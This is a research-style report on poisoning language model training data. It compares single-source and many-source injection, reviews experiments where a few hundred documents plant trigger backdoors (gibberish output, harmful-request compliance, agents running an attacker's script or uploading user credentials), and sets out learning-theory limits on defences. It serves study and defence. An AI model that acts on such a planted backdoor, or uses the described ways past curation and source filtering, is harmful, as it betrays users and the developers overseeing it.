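# Data poisoning through one source or many: threat models for language model training

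## What data poisoning is, and what one source or many means

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known cases to work on computer-worm detection in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Language models are much more exposed, because their developers gather text from a vast number of websites and suppliers that they do not control.

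In this report, a data source is a channel of training data that one party controls, such as a website, a contractor, a company that sells datasets, or a model that generates text. Concentrated injection places all the poison through one or a few sources that the attacker controls. Distributed injection places small amounts of poison in many sources. A developer can remove one bad website from its data with a single blocklist entry. It is harder to find one bad page on each of several hundred websites that give no other reason for distrust.

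### How a poisoned sample changes a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable in that context. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a document as a dataset in which each token is a label for the context before it. On this view, a poisoned document is one whose labels someone chose deliberately.

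Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a very simple kind of poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public-domain text, followed by a fixed string of characters and then several hundred random tokens. Every training step on such a document makes gibberish a little more probable after that string. The opening text differs from one poisoned document to the next, so the string is the only reliable sign that gibberish will follow. Training on the clean documents makes sensible text more probable everywhere else. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough to produce a model that writes normally until a prompt contains the string, and then writes nonsense.

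Hidden behaviour of this sort is called a backdoor, and the input that brings it out is the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. Gibberish is convenient for an experiment but of little use to an attacker. The same mechanism can also make a trigger cause worse behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger and have no reason to type it.

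The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the model after release. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes attacks that avoid this requirement by adding nothing to the user's prompt. They work on any input that matches the poisoned examples, for instance all text that contains a certain name or discusses political issues. Ordinary users then set off the behaviour without knowing it.

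### Kinds of poisoning attack

Backdoors are one of three broad types of poisoning, as usually classified by effect. The other two are availability poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything, and targeted poisoning, which changes its output only on a few chosen inputs and uses no trigger. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, adds subpopulation poisoning, which skews a model's treatment of one group of people while its overall accuracy stays high. Its example is a system for flagging online radicalisation that works well in general but keeps marking posts from one minority as high-risk.

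Poisoning can also be classified by the answers in the altered samples. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives an example a wrong answer, such as a harmful reply where a refusal belongs. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has an answer that a human checker would accept, which makes the samples harder to spot.

Sources define the terms differently. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an industry security guide, treats all data poisoning as an attack on a model's integrity, whereas NIST also lists it under attacks on availability. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use "poisoning" for tampering with the training procedure or the model itself. They classify this separately as model poisoning. They also found that some authors use "stealthiness" to mean that the poisoned data is hard to detect, while others use it to mean that there is little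 of it. An attack that spreads its samples widely may be stealthy in only one of these senses.

### Where the training data comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *K2-Horizon* describes one pretraining dataset in unusual detail: the 22 trillion tokens used for four of its six models. The web sources include Wikipedia, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, court opinions, patents and medical papers, along with three large collections of web pages, Common Crawl (a public archive of crawled pages), ClueWeb and HPLT. Before training, the developers sort the crawled pages by language, filter them by web address, clean them line by line, score their quality and remove personal information. They then remove duplicates across the whole collection. These steps are called curation, and a poisoned page has no effect unless it gets through them.

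Companies that sell access to their models disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, datasets hosted on GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed material, private datasets from other third parties, pages from the company's own crawler, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, synthetic data, and physical texts. It does not name the private suppliers or give each category's share, so an outsider could not count the sources.

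Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, with three main kinds of data:

- Demonstrations are prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by other models. The model learns to imitate them.
- Preference labels record which of two responses is better. Developers often use them to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score r. The probability that response A beats response B is then σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A poisoner can swap the two labels whenever the trigger appears in the prompt.
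- Graded tasks are problems with a check attached, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. The model tries, the check gives a score, and training favours whatever scored well. An attacker here would have to corrupt the task or the check.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written or rewritten, is used at every stage of training. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that synthetic data is making post-training less labour-intensive. Preference labels can also come from AI evaluators instead of human raters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

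According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can reach pretraining data by putting content on the web, while attacks on later stages assume access that an arbitrary web user does not have. This seems right as a rule, but outsiders can sometimes influence later stages too. *From Tokens To Agents* mentions Reddit upvotes as a source of preference data, and anybody with an account can upvote. Anthropic may train on chats in which users have clicked a feedback button. Souly and colleagues think attackers could also infiltrate paid contractors, but add that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning web data.

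### Threat models and four counts

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. It has four parts: the attacker's goal, access (which data they can tamper with), knowledge of the target system, and budget. Security researchers call attackers white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know little or nothing, and gray-box if they fall in between. An attacker's knowledge depends partly on what developers publish. The K2 developers published the code of their data pipelines, so an attacker could study the filters in advance. Anthropic's summary does not contain enough detail for this.

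The budget causes the most confusion. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples. That is a budget in samples, and it leaves open where the samples sit and who put them there. Fendley and colleagues define six measures of a poisoning attack, among them success rate, persistence under further training, and efficiency, which relates success to the amount of poisoned data. None of the six is a count of sources or of people. For the choice between one source and many, at least four numbers matter:

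- Poisoned samples: how many documents, demonstrations or labels carry the poison.
- Sources: how many websites, suppliers or other channels hold those samples.
- Identities: how many accounts, registered names or employees the attacker needs in order to place them.
- Stages: how many stages of training the poison reaches.

Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in a model's training data. The number of samples is 250 in every row below, while the other three counts can vary almost freely.

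| How the attacker places the 250 documents | Samples | Sources | Identities | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one website that the attacker owns | 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All on one forum, with a new account for each post | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 |
| One on each of 250 sites that share a login service | 250 | 250 | 1 | 1 |
| One on each of 250 sites, with a separate account for each | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
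| 200 on one website, 50 as demonstrations through a contractor | 250 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Different defences act on different columns. Blocking a domain deals with the attack on a single website but does almost nothing against 250 sites. Checks on new accounts hamper the forum attack but are no use against an attacker who owns the site. Removing duplicates across the whole dataset works wherever the documents sit. If all 250 are copies of one text, only one remains. Spreading copies over 250 sites therefore doesn't help the attacker, who needs 250 different texts.

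A threat model needs to count the stages separately because each can have its own suppliers and dataset. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the attacker a separate budget for each stage. They also distinguish one adversary who poisons several stages with the same trigger from several adversaries who don't know about each other. So the number of attackers can be larger or smaller than the number of identities.

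Poisoning can range from concentrated to distributed. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) describes this range with two parameters, k and p. The attacker controls k of the m parties that provide training data, and can corrupt each controlled party's data only up to a limit p, roughly the share of that party's data that is no longer honest. The attacker fully controls the chosen parties when p = 1, and partly controls every party when k = m and p < 1.

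Suppose m = 1,000 websites supply 1,000 documents each. An attacker could put 250 poisoned documents on one site (k = 1, p = 0.25) or one on each of 250 sites (k = 250, p = 0.001). The poisoned share of the whole dataset, p × k/m, is 0.00025 either way. But someone inspecting the single site would find that a quarter of its documents are poisoned, while someone inspecting one of the 250 sites would find one poisoned document in a thousand. Ten poisoned documents on each of 25 sites would fall in between.

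### When different names hide one source

Counting sources only makes sense if they are independent, meaning that compromising one gives no access to another. Separate names and owners do not guarantee this.

In early 2025 a buyer paid a six-figure sum for more than 30 plugins, small add-on programs for WordPress, the software that runs roughly 43% of all websites. According to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* (2026), the buyer hid code in an update that August and left it dormant for eight months. (A backdoor here is a secret way into a computer system, not a trained behaviour.) In April 2026 the code began to serve spam links and fake pages from the affected sites, but only to Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's search engine, so the sites' owners saw nothing unusual. The sites belonged to different people, but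 they amounted to one source for this attacker, who could reach them all through the plugins. The buyer was after search rankings, not language models. But crawlers that gather training text also fetch pages automatically, so the same method could feed them text that an owner checking the site in a browser would not see.

A single developer's listed sources can also overlap. *K2-Horizon* lists Common Crawl and HPLT separately, but HPLT's text comes from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The developers also based some of their synthetic text on documents retrieved from an index of 994 million pages of their web corpus, so a poisoned page could in principle affect data listed as "synthetic". Anthropic also uses Common Crawl, so one poisoned page might reach two developers' models.

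It can also be a mistake to assume that one listed source is under one person's control. Wikipedia is listed as one source, but thousands of people write it, and controlling one account does not give an attacker control of the others.

Which of the four counts is hard to raise depends on the attacker. A lone actor is one person or a very small group with little money and no inside access. An insider is someone with authorised access at a developer or data supplier. A state actor is a government or its agents, with enough money to run long operations, maintain many identities and recruit insiders.

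The same questions are useful for assessing any poisoning attack, in a laboratory or outside one. How many samples does the attack need, in how many sources, and are those sources independent? How many identities does it take to place the samples, and how many training stages must they reach? Who could meet all these requirements, and which defence, if any, would detect the attack?

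## How many poisoned documents it takes: the 250-document experiment

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues reported that the success of a poisoning attack on pretraining data depends on the number of poisoned documents, and hardly at all on their percentage of the dataset. In their main experiment, 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. Until then, researchers had usually stated the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the dataset. If that percentage were fixed, larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents.

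### The percentage assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, assuming an attacker could write 0.1% of the training tokens. They argued that an attacker could reach this share through Wikipedia alone. Earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the edits to enter its regular public copies. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their dataset, so altering 6.5% of it would poison a little under 0.3% of the dataset.

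The researchers tested four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private contents of its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product or a false fact. After pretraining, the models went through ordinary post-training on demonstrations and preference labels. Every attack except the one for harmful requests still had a measurable effect, and the gibberish attack also worked with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.

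This design could not separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, whatever its size. 0.1% therefore always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. For a dataset of 22 trillion tokens, like the one behind the K2 models, 0.1% would be 22 billion tokens, or about 13 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

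### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, known as "Chinchilla-optimal", for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the training data. They trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

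The documents were the gibberish kind described earlier and averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the old assumption.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
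| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues tested each model by having it continue 300 text openings, once with the trigger added and once without. They scored the continuations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that indicates noticeably degraded text.

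With 250 documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. Using 500 documents raised the smallest model's increase to the level of the others but did not strengthen the effect on the larger models. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

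### Why 100 documents failed

In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger had very little effect until the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The perplexity of the triggered text then climbed steeply and was in the hundreds by 200 to 300 documents. In the smallest model, the climb came later, at about 150 to 250. A run with 100 poisoned documents therefore ends just before the attack would begin to work.

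The timing fits this explanation. With 500 poisoned documents in the data, the climb began 20 to 25% of the way through training, after 100 to 125 of them. With 250, the climb began at 55 to 60% for the two largest models, after about 140 to 150. By then, those models had trained on more than twice as much clean text as in the 500-document case, but not many more poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues tried three numbers of poisoned documents, and 250 was the smaller of the two that worked. It is not a measured minimum, and the curves suggest that somewhat fewer might be enough.

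The main comparison also has a possible confound. The larger models had more clean data, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example. These two effects could cancel out, making the number of poisoned documents needed look constant. The runs with half and double the data help test this because they change the amount of clean text while the model stays the same. Attack success rose at about the same number of poisoned documents across this fourfold range of data.

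Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) allowed a wider test. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then searched for a simple formula to fit the results and got:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned samples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and n stops mattering. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Because of this small increase, the authors call the number "near-constant". They warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is better read as a summary of these runs than as a law.

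### Order and density

Training processes data in batches and updates the model's parameters once per batch, using all the examples in it. The same number of poisoned samples can therefore be spread over many updates or concentrated in a few.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the distribution of poisoned samples across batches matters. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). The frequency made little difference, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. However, when the share of poisoned samples in each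 poisoned batch was higher, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues guess that the model needs a certain number of sequential updates on poisoned data. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so 1,000 poisoned samples are spread over about ten updates at 10% density but only two at 50%. Each update is computed from the model as it stood before the batch, so the second half of a tightly packed batch mostly repeats what the first half contributed. They did not test this explanation directly, and they expect the effect to matter little for real attacks, where a few hundred documents among billions would rarely share a batch.

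In a related test, copies of Pythia from three points in its training, the last near the end, were trained further on batches containing only poisoned samples. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, so the amount of clean data already seen made no difference. But four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, far more than 250. Even if the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as the clean data grows, it can vary greatly with the behaviour being taught or the way the samples are arranged.

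The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how large each update to the model is. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Position mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Souly and colleagues compared three arrangements for the Llama backdoor:

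- Shuffled through the whole dataset, the poison worked best.
- Placed first, it was mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed wore the backdoor away. After 100,000 of them the success rate was close to zero.
- Placed last, it worked about as well as shuffled poison if there were at least 100 samples. It failed if the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, as it does in many training schedules, since the last samples then hardly change the model.

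In an exception to this pattern, twenty poisoned samples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The paper offers no good explanation, but suggests that the clean fine-tuning may somehow leave the model in a state where the backdoor is harder to learn.

An outside attacker normally can't control the order of the training data, because the developer decides it. Developers usually shuffle the data, which happens to give the attacker the best arrangement. Training on each supplier's data in a separate block might make poison from a single supplier less effective, at least if that block came early, but the experiment did not test this.

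### Surviving the rest of training

The gibberish models never went through post-training, so the experiment shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would remain in a finished product. In smaller tests with the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data weakened it slowly. They also simulated an alignment stage by training the models to answer German questions in English. This nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia, and 50 to 100 examples were enough to greatly weaken it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These conditions favoured the defender, though, because the training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

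*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a fuller test from October 2026. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean demonstrations, preference training and graded tasks to train models of up to 4 billion parameters as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and ordinary-looking file paths as the trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts.

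That is about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried lower rates with a rare string of characters as the trigger, a much weaker attack to begin with. It succeeded on 20% of prompts in one run at 0.1%, but on only 1.4% with 2,500 documents. So the backdoor barely survived a full training pipeline at ten times the number of documents in the gibberish experiment. These were single runs, and the result for 50,000 documents was lower, at 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to noise.

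The effect of a given number of documents also depended heavily on how they were written. The successful ones stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. In one setting, the prose versions reached 92.7%, while documents that imitated a conversation with an agent reached only 3.2%.

### Harder behaviours need more samples

The behaviour planted in the 250-document experiment was gibberish, and the models were much smaller than frontier ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result does not "by itself prove" that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data. This objection applies to most popular accounts of the result. Souly and colleagues themselves list more complex behaviours as an open question.

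In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to upload the user's credentials while doing the task it was given, once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. The model never learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data was not a useful predictor of success. These results support the claim that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, though only over a fairly narrow range of clean data. The number needed was several times higher than for the backdoor that makes a model output gibberish.

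Near the threshold, four runs with identical data but different random seeds ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, though their training loss was almost the same. An attacker who uses only the minimum number of poisoned documents therefore can't count on success, and a developer watching the loss would see nothing unusual.

### Larger models

If larger models learn faster from poison, the number of poisoned documents needed might fall as models grow. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour when the poison consisted of answers to harmful requests or politically biased text. For a backdoor that inserted flawed code in a particular year, the trend was in the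 same direction but was not statistically significant after the full five passes through the data. Among Google's Gemma-2 models, however, the larger versions seemed less affected.

Model size also had a strong effect in the agent experiment. With the same poison and the same 100 billion training tokens, the success rate with file paths as the trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues, however, saw a clear effect of size for only one of their attacks, which leaked prompts.

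These experiments don't establish how many poisoned documents it would take to backdoor a frontier model. Bowen and colleagues tested larger models but only in fine-tuning, and both they and the agent researchers kept the dataset the same size for every model. Among the experiments that scaled up pretraining data with model size, the largest model had 13 billion parameters. It seems more likely than not that larger models need no more poisoned documents for a simple backdoor, but this is an extrapolation.

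### When clean data helps the attacker

The constant-number claim suggests that clean data does little to protect a model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data makes the attack stronger. They fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets a name that went out of use after the 19th century. These examples alone had little effect. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users get current bird names, the model answered 72% of Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner, but rarely did so for other users.

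Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the old-fashioned names go with Michael or with questions about birds, because every example contains both. Training tends to link the behaviour to the birds. The clean examples have questions about birds without Michael, so only his name distinguishes the two groups. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself, and the attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

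*SilentCall* contains a similar result. As long as the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, most of the backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger. With more poisoned than clean examples, most of them also misbehaved on ordinary requests, which would reveal the attack. A supplier's dataset that looks harmless when a developer tests it alone could therefore become harmful once the developer mixes it with similar data from elsewhere.

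The share of poisoned data still matters for attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share ε of its pretraining data is corrupted. The rise was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. In a simple smooth model, a would be 2, because a little poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε and the loss near its lowest point grows with the square of the shift. Cutting the share tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponent was not a whole number, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information, but the damage still shrinks as the share falls.

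The difference probably arises because clean text almost never contains the attacker's trigger. Training on clean text constantly corrects a model that has become worse at ordinary writing, but it does little to correct the model's response to the trigger.

### Samples are not sources

Souly and colleagues placed their poisoned documents directly into the training data. They varied how the documents were spread over training time, but not how many websites or people they came from. Once a developer has shuffled the data, the same 250 documents have the same effect on training whether they came from one website or 250. The number of websites affects only whether the documents make it through crawling and curation.

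In its summary, Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of examples than by the difficulty of getting any page they control into a training set, and that someone with one guaranteed page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". If so, one dependable source is more useful to an attacker than many doubtful ones. But the experiment used 250 separate documents and did not test one very long page, which a developer might split into pieces that appear close together in training.

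## Corrupted sources and corrupted samples: what learning theory proves

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what any training method can achieve, shows that an attacker who corrupts a fifth of all samples can cause errors that no amount of extra data will remove. If the attacker instead corrupts a fifth of the sources, extra data can often remove the errors, as long as the learner knows which samples came from which source.

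Most of these results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes such as "spam" and "not spam". A classifier's error is the share of new inputs it gets wrong. A learner is any procedure that turns training data into a model. The theorems assume a worst-case attacker who knows the learner and the honest data and can put anything into the samples they control.

### When all the data is in one pile

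Leslie Valiant set out the standard theory of learning from examples in 1984. A year later, he suggested that learning might be "only feasible with very low error rates" in the data, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). Kearns and Li confirmed this in 1993. If each sample has a probability α of coming from the attacker, no learner can guarantee an error below about α/(1 − α), however many samples it has. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) states the same result in terms of the target error: no learner can guarantee an error of ε if the corrupted share of the data is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error of 1%, that limit is about 0.99% of the data.

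The proof uses two rules that agree on every input except x, which makes up a share p of the honest data. The attacker controls a share α of the whole dataset, so correctly labelled copies of x make up a share (1 − α)p. The attacker adds an equal number of copies of x with the opposite label, which takes up its entire share when α = (1 − α)p. The dataset now looks the same whichever rule is true. Any answer the learner gives for x is wrong under one of the two rules, and the error in that case is p = α/(1 − α). More data doesn't help, because the right and wrong copies of x increase together.

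In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz studied a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset before choosing which samples to replace. If one input makes up 2α of the data, this attacker can relabel half its copies, so the limit rises to 2α. With 20% of the samples corrupted, the limit is 25% for the weaker attacker and 40% for this one.

Both limits apply to models that always give the same answer to the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that a model that may answer at random, or equivalently gives probabilities, can do better. The first limit falls by half, to 12.5%, and the second falls to 1.5α, or 30%. Language models give probabilities, but even these reduced limits stay the same as the dataset grows.

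### Keeping the sources apart

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, asked what changes when data arrives in separate, labelled sources. Their attacker can rewrite all the data in some sources but none in the others, whose samples are all drawn independently from the same distribution.

Let α now be the share of sources that are corrupted, H the number of honest sources and n the number of samples in each source. Their Theorem 1 says that if α is below one half, there is a learner whose error is, with high probability, above that of the best available model by at most

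2 × s(Hn) + 6α × s(n)

Here s(n) limits how far any model's error on n honest samples can be from its true error. (The full statement also includes the permitted chance of failure.) The first term is what the learner would face with only the honest data, and the second is what the attack adds. For the model classes the theorem covers, s(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so both terms do too, and the error approaches the optimum.

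The learner first measures the distance between every pair of sources. This distance is the largest difference between a model's errors on the two sources, over all the models the learner could choose. The learner keeps each source that is close enough to at least half of the others and discards the rest. It then trains as usual on all the remaining data.

With enough samples, the honest sources are all close to one another, and since they are also in the majority, the learner trusts all of them. It can trust a corrupted source only if that source is close to at least one honest source, which means that every model has nearly the same error on both, so training on the corrupted source does little harm. The measured error on such a source can be off by up to 3 × s(n), and comparing the chosen model with the best one doubles this, which is where the 6 comes from.

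The learner doesn't need to know α. A similar guarantee, with a somewhat slower rate, holds even if the attacker inspects all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt. But if half the sources are corrupt, they can form a consistent group of their own, and the learner can't tell from the data which group is honest.

Konstantinov and colleagues ignore computing time. Theorem 1 proves that recovery is possible, but developers could not run the method on a large neural network because they would have to search every possible setting of the network for the greatest difference between two sources.

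Theorem 2 shows that the learner needs to know which source each example came from. If it pools all the data before training, an attacker with even one source can, on some problems, cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than one in twenty. The attacker fills the corrupted sources with wrongly labelled copies of a rare input, as in the older proof. At α = 20% this bound is only about 3%, but it doesn't shrink with more data, and it holds for any training method applied to the pool. The result applies to developers who shuffle all their data together and keep no record of where each piece came from.

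Theorem 3 shows that, on some problems, an attacker can cause an error above α/(8n) however many sources there are, again with a probability of more than one in twenty. Each source therefore has to grow for the error to approach zero, and adding more sources may not help. When each source contains only one sample, corrupting 20% of the sources is the same as corrupting 20% of the samples, so the older limits apply.

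This makes web data difficult to handle, because a developer has to decide what counts as a source. If every website is a source, most sources are too small to compare reliably. If a whole web crawl is one source, it has plenty of samples, but a few bad pages make the entire source corrupted.

### Two million poisoned samples in ten sources

Suppose a developer has ten sources of one million samples each, and an attacker can poison two million samples in total. We can illustrate Theorem 1 with the simplified function s(n) = √(100/n). The real function depends on the models considered, and there may be no useful one for language models because they can memorise so much of their training data.

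If the attacker fills two sources completely, α is 0.2 and eight honest sources remain. Then s(1,000,000) = 0.01 and s(8,000,000) ≈ 0.0035. The bound is 2 × 0.0035 + 6 × 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.019, so the learner's error is at most 1.9 percentage points above the best possible. The table shows what happens when the attacker spreads the same two million samples more widely.

| Placement of the two million samples | Share of sources corrupted | What theory says about the error |
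|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 in each of two sources | 20% | at most 1.9 points above the best |
| 500,000 in each of four sources | 40% | at most 3.2 points above the best |
| 400,000 in each of five sources | 50% | Theorem 1 no longer applies |
| 200,000 in each of ten sources | 100% | no guarantee below 25% |

In the last row, all ten sources are corrupted in the same way, so comparing them reveals nothing. The data is equivalent to a single dataset in which the attacker controls 20% of the samples. The 25% is the limit for a model without randomness. If every source had a hundred times as many samples, the bound in the first row would fall to 0.19 points, but the 25% limit would not change.

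Even in the first row, the attack raises the bound, which would be 0.6 points if all ten sources were honest. A developer who knew that one particular source was honest, and trained on it alone, would have a bound of 2 points. Under this s(n), using all ten sources when two are corrupt is hardly better than using a single trusted one.

### Sources that differ from one another

Real sources do not all draw from one distribution. A filter that keeps only sources resembling at least half of the others might discard the court opinions, patents and medical papers in the K2 developers' data. A looser filter would keep them, but it would also make it easier for poisoned sources to pass.

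Mahloujifar and colleagues let each party have its own distribution and prove that an attacker can raise the average error on a chosen test example by an amount proportional to p × k/m, the poisoned share of all the data, provided the error was not negligible beforehand. The attack needs no wrong labels. The attacker draws a plausible sample, simulates the rest of the data collection and training, and keeps the sample with a probability equal to the resulting error. Otherwise, the attacker draws again.

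In the ten-source example, p × k/m is 0.2 whether the attacker fills two sources or a fifth of each of the ten, so this result does not show the advantage that Theorem 1 gives the defender against a concentrated attack. However, the guaranteed damage can be small. If the model gets an example wrong in half of all training runs, a share of 0.2 raises the error to only about 52.5%.

The two results are compatible. The learner of Theorem 1 leaves little error for such an attack to increase when the sources are large and alike, but when only one source covers a subject, the learner has nothing to check that source against.

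Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much differences between honest sources reduce the share of corrupted sources that training can tolerate. In their setting, each source keeps its own data and sends only gradients, the directions in which its data would push the model's parameters. G is a fixed amount of disagreement between honest gradients, and B measures how much the disagreement grows with the size of the average gradient. No method can give a guarantee once the corrupted share reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is one half if B = 0, one third if B = 1 and one sixth if B = 2. With B = 2, two corrupted sources out of ten are therefore too many. Even below the threshold, an error proportional to G² can remain.

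El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that no large model trained on text from many people can be both highly accurate and secure. A malicious contributor is hard to pick out because genuine contributors also differ from one another. Different people would complete "my name is" differently, for example, and writing style alone often identifies an author. The argument extends theorems about estimating an average from corrupted data to language models by analogy, so it is not a proof. But it gives good reason to doubt that comparing sources would work well as a defense on ordinary text.

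### Rare triggers and average error

A model can also satisfy a bound on average error and still contain a backdoor. A guarantee of 1.9 percentage points allows any behaviour on 1.9% of inputs. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, a backdoor that works every time adds at most one billionth to the average error.

The filter in Theorem 1 would not stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested either, even if all the poison were in one source. The filter protects against a source full of bad data, but 250 poisoned documents in one of the million-sample sources can change any model's measured error on that source by at most 250/1,000,000, or 0.025 percentage points. Under the simplified s(n), the learner has to allow two honest sources to differ by 2 points, so it would almost certainly trust the poisoned source.

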